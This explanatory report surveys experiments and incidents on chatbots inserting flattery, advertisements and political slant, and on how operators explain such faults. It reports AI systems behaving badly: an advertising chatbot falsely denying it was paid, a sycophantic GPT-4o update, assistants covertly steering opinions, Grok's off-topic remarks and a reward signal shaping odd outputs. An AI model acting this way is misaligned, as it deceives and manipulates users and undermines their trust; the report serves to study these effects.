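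The trust score averages questions about the quality of the information with questions about impartiality, such as whether the advice seemed free of a hidden agenda. A student who found the chatbot well informed but biased could give it the same score as one who found it fair but poorly informed. In written comments, fourteen students in the opposing group credited the chatbot with helping them prepare for the discussion, and eight of them valued its reasoning. Three students called it pushy or rigid, and two complained that it changed its opinion, which it had to do whenever a student agreed with it because it was instructed to oppose the user. The comments suggest that students respected its arguments more than its sincerity, but the numbers are very small.

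The opposing chatbot was the least trusted but changed the most minds, counting a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change. Its lead over the balanced chatbot was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but its lead over the agreeable one was not. An opposing chatbot also has more room to move people than an agreeable one, so the comparison doesn't measure persuasive skill alone. Still, it shows that lower trust need not mean less influence. Song and colleagues caution that few people build their identity around economic growth and the environment, and that the result may not carry over to politics or religion.

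Sun and Wang separately tested the effects of agreement and praise, which the GPT-4o update of April 2025 had combined. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The conversations lasted just under six minutes on average. The chatbot either adopted the user's view or kept presenting pros and cons, and it either praised the user or stayed neutral in tone. Participants then rated its authenticity, meaning whether its answers seemed genuine or faked to please them.

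| Tone | Kept presenting both sides | Adopted the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem less genuine if it also praised them, but more genuine if its tone was neutral. Twenty-six participants who received both praise and agreement expressed scepticism in their comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Some participants who used the neutral chatbot took its agreement as a compliment to their reasoning. One wrote, "I think I was making good points," and did not believe that the chatbot's programming was the reason it agreed, although it had been instructed to take the user's side.

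This interaction between tone and agreement is small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity once the other factors are set aside (p = 0.033). Judging by the published standard errors, neither row of the table shows a convincing difference, so the evidence for the crossing pattern is stronger than the evidence for the difference in either row. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81 on a scale of warmth and friendliness.

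Sun and Wang measured trust separately from authenticity and divided it into *cognitive trust* (whether the chatbot seems reliable and expert), *affective trust* (whether it seems to care) and the intention to keep using it. They estimate that praise made agreement seem less genuine, which reduced the benefit of agreement by 0.16 points for cognitive trust, 0.14 for affective trust and 0.12 for intention. These estimates assume that authenticity causes trust, but people who already trusted the chatbot may instead have judged it more genuine.

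Praise also strengthened the sense of human contact, which went with higher trust of every kind, especially affective trust. Agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which went with higher cognitive trust and more interest in using the chatbot again. A flattering chatbot can therefore gain trust by being pleasant while losing some by seeming fake. The study tested the interaction on authenticity and not directly on trust, so it does not rank the four versions by how much people trusted them.

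### Advertisements inside answers

An advertisement in the middle of an answer is closer to a typical editorial insertion, because the user asked for something else. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Their software inferred the topic of each request and the user's interests, chose a matching product at random from a list of ten, and instructed the model to mention it in the answer where relevant. In a test on 1,000 real ChatGPT requests, 433 of the answers contained the product.

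In one experiment, 179 Americans used a chatbot after being told that the study was about its personality. About a third saw no advertisements, a third saw unlabelled advertisements, and a third saw the same kind of advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. Participants wrote stories, meal plans and cover letters, then used the chatbot as they liked. They typically sent about 20 messages, and the chatbot brought up advertised products about eight times per conversation.

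In each group shown advertising, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as paid content. One participant said that LinkedIn Learning was a trustworthy brand and raised no concern. Others took the advertisers' links for references and thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources. Labelling the advertising did not help much. Tang, Sun and colleagues' *Ads That Talk Back*, a later version of the study, reports that 51.7% of the people who received the label noticed it and two clicked on it. The 2024 version gave the number of clicks as three in one place and four in another, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

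Of the six groups, the one shown unlabelled advertisements by GPT-4o rated the chatbot highest for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance. The group shown labelled advertisements by GPT-4o gave lower ratings on every measure, but still rated the chatbot more helpful and credible than people who saw no advertisements did. Disclosure therefore reduced the advantage that the advertisements had created, at least while nobody had raised the subject.

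The answers with advertisements probably weren't better. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers from the smaller GPT-4o mini, it scored those written under the advertising instructions lower in every category. The people in the experiment used other models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that mentioning a brand confidently can make an answer look better researched than it is.

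Later in the questionnaire, the researchers asked directly about advertising, and participants gave harsher opinions. Twenty-six people named manipulation as a drawback, and 22 said the advertisements or product placement had reduced their trust. Some felt angry and tricked. Participants who had seen no advertisements also disliked the idea, so part of this reaction was to advertising in chatbots generally.

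The study also has some evidence of reliance. Twenty-seven people asked the chatbot about a product it had advertised, with questions such as whether an educational service was affordable. Only seven people in the whole study clicked a link in an answer. Twenty-one said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but some of them were in the groups without advertisements, so this number doesn't measure the advertisements' effect.

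One participant asked for help with a cover letter for a teaching job, and the chatbot added a passage about using Canva, a design service, to make classroom materials. The participant objected. An applicant who missed the passage would have sent an employer an advertisement, and possibly a false claim about their experience, under their own name.

People who noticed the advertisements mostly responded by talking to the chatbot. About 18 asked it about the advertising or told it to stop. GPT-4o usually complied, while GPT-3.5 struggled to leave the products out. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise. The chatbot denied it, and the participant concluded, "It LIED to me."

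The experiment exaggerates how often a commercial chatbot would advertise, since the software promoted a product in every answer where it was even remotely relevant. The groups were also small, with 28 to 31 people each. Tang and colleagues report that the unlabelled GPT-4o group responded to products 19.1% more positively than any other group. If that means percentage points, the difference is about six people. The researchers also excluded 21 of their 200 recruits, including anyone who withdrew after learning about the deception, so the final sample may lack some of the people it offended most.

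### Political slant and neutral answers

The experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall was much larger. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared answers head to head without knowing which model had produced them.

On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models. Republicans saw it in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans thought it was stronger. People saw OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's, which they could barely distinguish from neutral. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived slant, despite Musk's promises of unbiased output. Harrison published these results in May 2025, before xAI rewrote Grok's prompt that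 July.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Participants saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree.

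That instruction produced the experiment's most practical result. It made the models use words such as "complex" and "careful" more often, and people found the answers less slanted, of higher quality and easier to trust. The effect on perceived slant was strongest among Republicans, Polarization Research Lab notes. Republicans also became more interested in using the models, but the researchers call this gain modest, so a neutral tone is unlikely to win over many people who avoid chatbots.

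Perceived slant reflects whether users think a chatbot is fair, so it is a good indicator of whether they trust its motives but a poor indicator of its accuracy. Hall acknowledges that people may find a false answer neutral and a true one biased, and that neutrality can favour the status quo. A chatbot can reasonably give both sides on the death penalty, which is a dispute about values, but who won the 2020 election is a matter of fact. If America.gov had answered that question with careful arguments on both sides, some of Trump's supporters might have trusted it more, but it would have been a worse source of information.

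### Applying the results to unexpected remarks

None of these experiments tested a chatbot that adds political commentary to an unrelated answer, such as by discussing South Africa after a question about a cat. In two of them, people had come to discuss an issue, and in the political one the questions called for a judgement. The advertisements and the praise are closer to editorial insertions because nobody requested them. But the advertisements were meant to be relevant to the request, and neither the advertisements nor the praise was political.

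The fall of almost a full point in the debate experiment could be too low or too high an estimate for a stray political remark, because context probably makes a large difference. An opposing argument is useful in a practice debate, and some of the students appreciated it. It has no use in a soup recipe, so people may be less forgiving and wonder why it is there. But the opposing chatbot disagreed in every reply, while a stray remark may appear once in a hundred conversations.

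Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people to look for slant, so their results don't show how many would have noticed it while reading an answer for some other purpose. The advertising study is a better guide to ordinary use because it didn't mention advertisements at first, and many people missed even the label. Grok's remarks about South Africa were much harder to miss. Opinions that people overlook might still change what they think.

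Trust also depends on the motive users suspect. Most internet users know why a company would promote a meal-planning app. A political remark leaves more room for suspicion, though users who share the opinion may not mind it.

A direct test would use nonpolitical requests. Researchers could give one group plain answers, a second group answers that include a harmless, irrelevant mention of a goblin, and two more groups answers that include a political remark they either agree or disagree with. Comparing the goblin group with the political groups would separate the effect of going off topic from the effect of politics. To measure reliance, researchers could then have the chatbot advise everyone on factual questions, deliberately giving some wrong answers, and count how often people followed the bad advice. If people who had read a political remark they disagreed with rejected good and bad advice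 equally often, the remark would have made them more suspicious but no better at judging answers.

### Apologies and explanations

OpenAI and xAI published apologies or explanations after their incidents. None of the four experiments tested whether such statements restore trust. The "Sponsored" label comes close, because it explained why a product was in the answer, and it lowered ratings. Gulati and Oliver argue more generally that people may trust a chatbot partly because they don't know how it works, so telling them more can reduce their trust.

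An explanation might repair users' trust in a company's motives but damage their trust in its competence. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward signal, which should reassure users that nobody intended them, but it also disclosed that it had trained several models before finding the fault. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for Grok's remarks about South Africa. It denied responsibility for the opinion, which users who already suspected Musk had little reason to accept, and admitted that one person could change what Grok told the public.

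The source of the explanation probably matters as well, because a user who has just noticed an insertion has reason to doubt the chatbot's own account of it. The participant who asked the advertising chatbot about payment came away angrier, and Grok's contradictory accounts of itself probably reassured few people.

To test an apology properly, researchers would have to show people an insertion and then randomly assign them to receive nothing, a bare apology, an explanation, or an explanation with evidence they could check. The group that receives nothing is essential because anger fades and trust may recover by itself. Some weeks later, the researchers should measure trust again and check whether people have gone back to relying on the chatbot. Even an apology that restored trust would be good for users only if the operator had also fixed the fault. Otherwise, it would lead people to trust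 a chatbot that still inserts opinions.

### What usage figures can show

Companies sometimes announce how many people use their chatbots, and it is tempting to compare the totals before and after an incident. For the cases described earlier, such totals can't isolate the effect of the insertions:

- xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after it disabled Grok's replies on X. A rise in use that week could reflect interest in the new model, or curiosity about the scandal.
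- Google turned off Gemini's pictures of people for about six months in 2024. People stopped generating them because they couldn't, whatever they thought of Google.
- OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o was fully available for only a few days. Even if hundreds of thousands of people had left in disgust, ordinary growth could have hidden it.

User totals also don't show partial losses of trust. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about politics but uses it every day for coding still counts as a user. On X, many people read Grok's replies because someone else tagged it, so they may keep seeing its replies even if they distrust it completely.

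High use does not prove that users trust a chatbot either, as OpenAI's favourable A/B results for the flattering update showed. Still, that test compared two groups of users over the same period, which makes it a better comparison than a before-and-after total.

Operators could make a similar comparison after an accident. Grok did not bring up South Africa every time, so xAI could compare people who received the remark on 14 May with people who asked similar questions in the same hours and got a normal answer. If the first group came back less often over the following month, or opened more of the sources that Grok cited, the remark would be a likely reason. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because they do not have records of who saw which reply.

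## Slant that users do not notice

A slanted answer can reduce people's trust in a chatbot only if they notice the slant. If they don't notice it, their trust ratings don't change, even if the slant affects their opinions or purchases, so an operator that tracks only those ratings won't detect the problem.

Most of the evidence concerns slant in the choice of words, arguments or facts, which is harder to remove from an answer than an off-topic remark about goblins. This evidence is still the best guide to how an inserted opinion might affect users who do not notice it.

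### Opinions suggested while people write

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Everyone else had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

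The researchers deliberately gave the model a strong slant. Their software put a hidden instruction before each participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group, why it is bad. The model tended to drift towards the opinion of a writer who disagreed, so the software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Anthropic's reminders to Claude also use hidden added text, but for a different purpose.

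People in the control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Participants whose writing assistant favored one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side. Laziness explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from suggestions. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still shifted toward the assistant's side, though about half as much as those who finished in under 160 seconds.

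Participants' stated opinions also shifted. In a survey later in the same session, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects were small by the usual conventions, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported, and 30% of those whose views it opposed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Even in the opposed group, 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. Because nobody used a neutral assistant, the experiment cannot show whether the slant affected these ratings, but a company that received such ratings would have little reason to investigate.

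The division into supported and opposed participants is approximate because it relies on what people remembered thinking before the task. Jakesch and colleagues asked about this only at the end, to avoid committing people to a position, and the assistant had apparently shifted those recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. Someone who misremembers their old opinion is unlikely to report that it has changed.

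### Warnings that did not help

Members of the same team found the same effect on more divisive subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

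This time the researchers also tested warnings, telling some people beforehand that the assistant would be biased and others afterwards that it had been. Neither message reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American.

One explanation is that people had written the slanted views themselves. Psychologists have long argued that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. A general warning also doesn't identify the slanted sentences. If a suggestion is true but one-sided, a suspicious writer may find nothing in it to reject.

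These warnings may therefore still work for chatbots whose answers people only read. A more specific notice might also work better, such as one that names the side the assistant favours and gives the strongest argument the assistant left out.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people talked freely with a liberal, conservative or unbiased model. Those who talked with a biased model moved towards its positions, even when these conflicted with their party loyalties. People who already knew more about AI moved slightly less, but the correlation was weak and they may have differed in other ways, so this does not show that teaching people about AI would protect them.

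### Summaries that change the tone

A model can slant a text without being told to. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise Amazon reviews of electronics and news interviews from CNN and NPR. GPT-4o mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

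*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of its own researchers' work, gives 26.5% as the share of reviews whose sentiment changed. But that figure is an average that also includes interviews, which changed more often. The table combines results from the paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, with figures for two models that Alessa and colleagues added during peer review.

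| Model | Reviews changed | Interviews changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% |

Labelling mistakes may account for some of these changes. GPT-4o mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors were independent, at least one of the two labels would be wrong in about 15% of pairs (1 − 0.92²), which is roughly the steadiest model's entire rate of change. The errors are probably related, because a confusing review tends to produce a confusing summary, so the true distortion is likely to be smaller. None of the models is comparable to the leading ones of 2026, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots.

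The researchers then tested whether a changed tone affects buying. Seventy people read either original reviews that were neutral or negative, or summaries that wrongly made them sound positive. They chose the product in about 84% of cases after reading the summary and 52% after reading the review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for it after reading the summary. ScienceBlog's *chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers. If so, 52% is close to chance.

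Headlines reported that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the gap in percentage points, after rounding. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the exact shares as 83.7% and 52.3%, which means people were 60% more likely to choose the product.

The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, so neither number describes the effect of an ordinary AI summary. In the four models for which they published a breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3 mini. A shopper who reads many AI summaries may therefore see less enthusiastic descriptions of products than the reviewers gave.

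The slant was a by-product of summarising, although the researchers selected the cases that readers saw. Summaries are also shorter and tidier than reviews, so a group that read accurate summaries of the same reviews would have shown how much of the gap came from the false tone. One peer reviewer objected that human summarisers might distort just as much, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that their work does not settle this.

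They did not report warning any readers, but they did instruct the models to be unbiased summarisers and not alter the text's sentiment. With this instruction, Llama 3 8B's changes in interviews fell from 21.9% to 21.0%, but those in reviews rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. An operator therefore can't assume that adding such a line to its system prompt will work.

### History written by GPT-4o

Political slant can also arise without anyone asking for it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read factually accurate summaries that GPT-4o wrote either in its default manner or with a deliberately liberal or conservative slant.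 Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

| Summary | Mean opinion, 1 (conservative) to 5 (liberal) | Effect relative to Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Compared with Wikipedia's accounts, GPT-4o's default summaries moved opinion a tenth of a point in the liberal direction, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. This was half the effect of the deliberately liberal version. The result does not show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia was closer to neutral.

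The finding about default summaries is fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, they found no significant effect in any of the three groups, and a further statistical test gave moderate support for the absence of an effect. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, since the average cannot change unless it changes in at least one group. The experiment was also small for such a slight effect. If its four groups were equal in size, each had about 480 readers, which gives roughly a 58% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. About 800 readers per group would raise the chance to 80%.

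Summaries with a deliberate liberal slant influenced readers of every ideology, while those with a conservative slant had a significant effect only on conservatives. The researchers suggest that the conservative instruction may have worked against the model's own tendencies. They also found that GPT-4o usually framed similar events in a liberal way, even with a simpler prompt. However, they tested only one model and showed readers summaries of only two events.

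The published report gives no figures for readers' trust or for how many noticed the slant, and the researchers did not test warnings. *Generating the Past*, a companion study by the same team (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), found one reason trust might remain high: people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from Wikipedia articles or expert blog posts. A reader could reasonably value a summary for teaching them more even if it also slightly changed their opinion.

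### Whether the effects last

None of these studies shows that the influence lasts. People answered the questions or chose a product in the same session, and a difference of a tenth of a point may have disappeared by the next day. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the GPT-4o experiment, one of the researchers calls the effects "modest" but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts, which the experiment did not test.

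Experiments on other tasks make it plausible that some of a biased system's influence persists after people stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified medical images with help from a biased system, then kept making its errors when they worked without it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where a biased AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Both tasks involved judging images, and people may hold those judgements less firmly than their political views.

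In a proper test, researchers would give people slanted or neutral answers over several weeks, then ask for their opinions a month after the last answer. They should also measure trust throughout, to show directly whether opinions can change while trust stays the same.

### How many answers an auditor needs

Users reported Grok's remarks about South Africa within hours because one reply about a cat was enough to show that something was wrong. A summary of a strike that is slightly more sympathetic to the strikers looks normal by itself, so nobody posts a screenshot. *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists the GPT-4o finding as an incident, but the evidence came from the experiment, not from users' complaints.

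Even a clear insertion is hard to measure if it is rare. Suppose chatbot A adds a political remark to 1% of its answers and chatbot B to 2%. Someone who asks 20 questions a month would see one about every five months from A and every two and a half months from B. That person could not tell that B added them twice as often.

An auditor who collects 100 answers each from A and B can expect one remark from A and two from B. That difference is easy to miss by chance, because about 39% of the time B's sample would contain no more remarks than A's.

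A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each chatbot:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the chatbots are the same, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Jakesch and colleagues used the same 80% standard to decide how many people to recruit.

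- Variation: 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0295
- Squared difference: 0.01² = 0.0001
- Answers from each chatbot: 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,313

The auditor therefore needs about 4,600 answers in total, with roughly 23 remarks expected from A and 46 from B. Checking a single chatbot against a fixed limit of 1% would take only about 980, because only one rate is uncertain.

Detecting differences in rarer insertions requires far more answers. An auditor would need about 235,000 from each system to distinguish a rate of 0.01%, the ceiling OpenAI gave for political bias across all ChatGPT responses, from a rate of 0.02%. The auditor could reduce that number by asking only political questions, where the remarks are likely to be more common, but would then miss remarks in answers on other subjects, such as recipes.

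Marking errors increase the number of answers an auditor needs. If the people or models marking the answers catch every real remark but wrongly flag 1% of clean answers, the measured rates become about 2% and 3%, and the auditor needs about 3,900 answers from each chatbot. The questions also have to vary, because asking one question 2,313 times would measure the rate for that question precisely but reveal little about the rest of the service.

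An operator can draw a varied sample from its own traffic and match each answer to the prompt and model version in use at the time. Outside auditors have to guess what people ask, and the company may change the model before they finish collecting the answers.

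## Who answers for an insertion: rules, explanations and law

Operators have records that outside auditors lack, so when a chatbot inserts an opinion, the public depends on what the operator promised beforehand, what it discloses afterwards, and what a court or government can make it do. OpenAI and Anthropic have made detailed promises about unrequested opinions. The law that addresses such opinions most directly, a US order of July 2025, covers only AI that the federal government buys.

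### What the companies promise

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibits models from steering users towards an agenda of their own by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts, emphasising or omitting certain viewpoints, or refusing to discuss controversial topics. Under the spec, a model asked about a moral question such as euthanasia should normally describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

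OpenAI also treats moralising as a fault. In one example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The answer OpenAI rejects dwells on the nation's unfinished work and suggests supporting social justice. The approved answer starts with "Absolutely!" and praises the holiday as a way to honour history and appreciate freedom. A plain yes would have been enough, so the approved answer also contains an insertion, though one that agrees with the user.

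Other rules require unrequested remarks. In another example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights and feels closer to "universal truths" asks for the cheapest direct flight to Iceland the next day. The approved answer lists no flights and recommends rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one. The model should also add a short disclaimer by default when it answers legal, medical and financial questions. Some users who complain about being lectured may therefore have received the answer OpenAI wanted.

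OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation, but both developers and users can override the rule on objectivity. A model instructed to oppose affirmative action may therefore argue against it without mentioning the instruction. Yet if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles, the model has to say that it can't answer in miles, because silently switching to kilometres would mislead the user. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where third-party customisation must not introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

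OpenAI announced further updates to the rules in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither announcement mentions a change to the sections on agendas or objectivity. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for both flattery and needless corrections.

Anthropic addresses unrequested opinions more directly in its constitution for Claude, saying that Claude should generally avoid volunteering political opinions, "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do". It also lists "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked" among the familiar faults of an overcautious model. The comparison is helpful because most people know how a pharmacist or bank clerk behaves with customers. But Anthropic still has to decide which opinions are political, and a remark about diet or policing may seem political to one customer and obvious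 to another.

Google's published approach to the Gemini app is shorter. Under it, Gemini should not judge the user's point of view, and should offer a range of views when a user asks for its opinion without sharing their own. xAI does not appear to have a comparable rulebook. It publishes Grok's system prompts, which have the advantage of being actual instructions rather than aspirations. But xAI can rewrite a prompt overnight without breaking a promise, as it did several times in July 2025.

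### Who interprets the promises

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In its announcement of a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec, OpenAI also calls it a "north star" that the company keeps refining. A user who gets a political lecture can point to the rule against it, but has no obvious way to enforce an aim that OpenAI admits it has not fully met.

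OpenAI writes the rules and also has its own interests to protect. One of the goals it balances in the document is maintaining its "license to operate". This is a reasonable concern for any business, but it gives OpenAI a reason to be more careful about opinions that anger regulators than about those that only annoy users.

Publishing the rules is voluntary as well. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, includes the objection that a complete set of rules is of little use unless the company commits to keep publishing it. Otherwise, OpenAI could start keeping the real rules secret next year without breaking any commitment. The objector also wants companies to publish the rules for models they use only internally. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models, so it does not fully meet that demand either.

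*SpecEval* (2025) offers a partial outside check. It tested models against their developers' published rules and, in the main analysis, had each model judge its own answers. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. When a model marks its own answers as breaking the rules, its developer has little room to dispute the result. A pass is less informative, for the same reason as in OpenAI's bias test, so the study also tried rules and judges from other companies. Its code and data are public, so others can repeat the work.

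Finding out who is responsible inside a company is harder still. For *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek for a named employee, manager or board member accountable for responsible AI, and found none. They also found that the companies' websites and terms of use had little connection to their technical documents, so a reader could not trace a promise to the training that was supposed to fulfil it.

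Aaronson and Moreno mainly studied users' rights and welfare, including how chatbots respond to people in distress, and did not study editorial insertions. They also asked the chatbots about their makers' policies, which they acknowledge doesn't produce verified information. Older models tended to describe protecting users as an ethical duty, while newer ones said the responsibility lay with human developers and operators. That is sensible, but it doesn't help someone with a complaint if those humans remain anonymous. Aaronson and Moreno propose that governments require each company to set up a complaints portal and appoint someone to make sure complaints get a response.

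### How the post-mortems compare

The table compares the companies' explanations of the five incidents for which they published one. The times are counted from different events because some companies did not disclose when a fault began.

| Incident | Time to explanation | Cause named | Evidence offered | Person or team identified | Remedy | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
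| Gemini's pictures, 2024 | One day after Google turned the feature off | Tuning to show a range of people; excessive caution | None beyond the description | None blamed; a named executive wrote the account | A pause and more testing | Only the later pictures |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Five days after release began; fuller account three days later | Several training changes, including a signal from user ratings | Description of the signals and tests, without key figures | None; OpenAI called the release its own wrong decision | Return to the old version; new release tests | Only the change in behaviour |
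| Grok on South Africa, 2025 | Less than 43 hours after the edit | Unauthorised prompt edit | Time of the edit | Unnamed; apparently an employee | Public prompts, stricter review, monitoring team | Only the public prompts, and imperfectly |
| Grok's antisemitism, 2025 | Three days after xAI disabled the replies | Retired instructions restored by an update | Text of the instructions; ablations without figures | None | Removal of the instructions; more tests | The text, partly; the ablations, no |
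| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | About five months after the first internal count | Reward for the Nerdy personality | Usage rates, reward audit, search of training data | None | Removal of the reward and examples; ban in Codex | The ban, yes; the training, no |

Across the five incidents, the slowest explanation was the most detailed, and the two fastest gave the least evidence. One reason is that a slower response allows more time to investigate. Another is that OpenAI's mistake involved goblins, which are harmless and rather funny, so the company could describe it without admitting to political bias or danger. Five incidents are too few to tell how much each reason contributed.

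Anthropic has not published a comparable account of Claude's long-conversation reminders, perhaps because it considers them intended behavior rather than a fault. The agencies behind America.gov have not explained why its answers changed.

Companies also withdraw models with hardly any explanation. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags". OpenAI announced this in one sentence, without specifying what kind of content had triggered the flags. The monitoring seems to have worked well, but readers cannot tell whether the model had been inserting opinions, breaking safety rules or setting off false alarms.

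### Employees, old code and management

xAI blamed an employee for the February 2025 prompt edit and implied that another was responsible in May. In July, it blamed old instructions. Critics can fairly object that none of these explanations addresses the decisions of the people in charge. Managers decide who can edit a live prompt, which tests a change must pass and how quickly staff can turn the bot off. If an employee could change Grok's prompt without asking anyone in February, management had almost three months to prevent the same thing before May. The July explanation raises similar questions about who left retired instructions where an update could restore them and who approved that update.

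The usual reply is that an early explanation is bound to be incomplete. In the first days, a company has to stop the fault, preserve records and find out what happened. If it hurries, it may identify the wrong person, and employees may hide mistakes if they expect public blame. Many software companies therefore write "blameless" post-mortems, which describe how a process failed without naming the person who triggered the failure.

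This is a good reason not to name the person who edited Grok's prompt, but it doesn't justify leaving out the process. xAI's May statement was nearly the opposite of a blameless post-mortem, because it blamed someone's misconduct without explaining how that person had got around the review. A company whose first account is incomplete should still publish a fuller one later, as OpenAI did about ChatGPT's flattery. As far as is publicly known, xAI has not published a comparable follow-up to its May statement.

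Sometimes management's role is visible without a post-mortem. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts that in July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely source of Grok's political changes, although a change this quick could also have come from a prompt. Either way, Grok's answer to a political question changed after its owner publicly promised to change it. This was not an insertion, because the user had asked for a judgement, but the episode makes it harder to attribute Grok's politics purely to employees and code.

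### The American rule on ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles.

The first is truth-seeking. Models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

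The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

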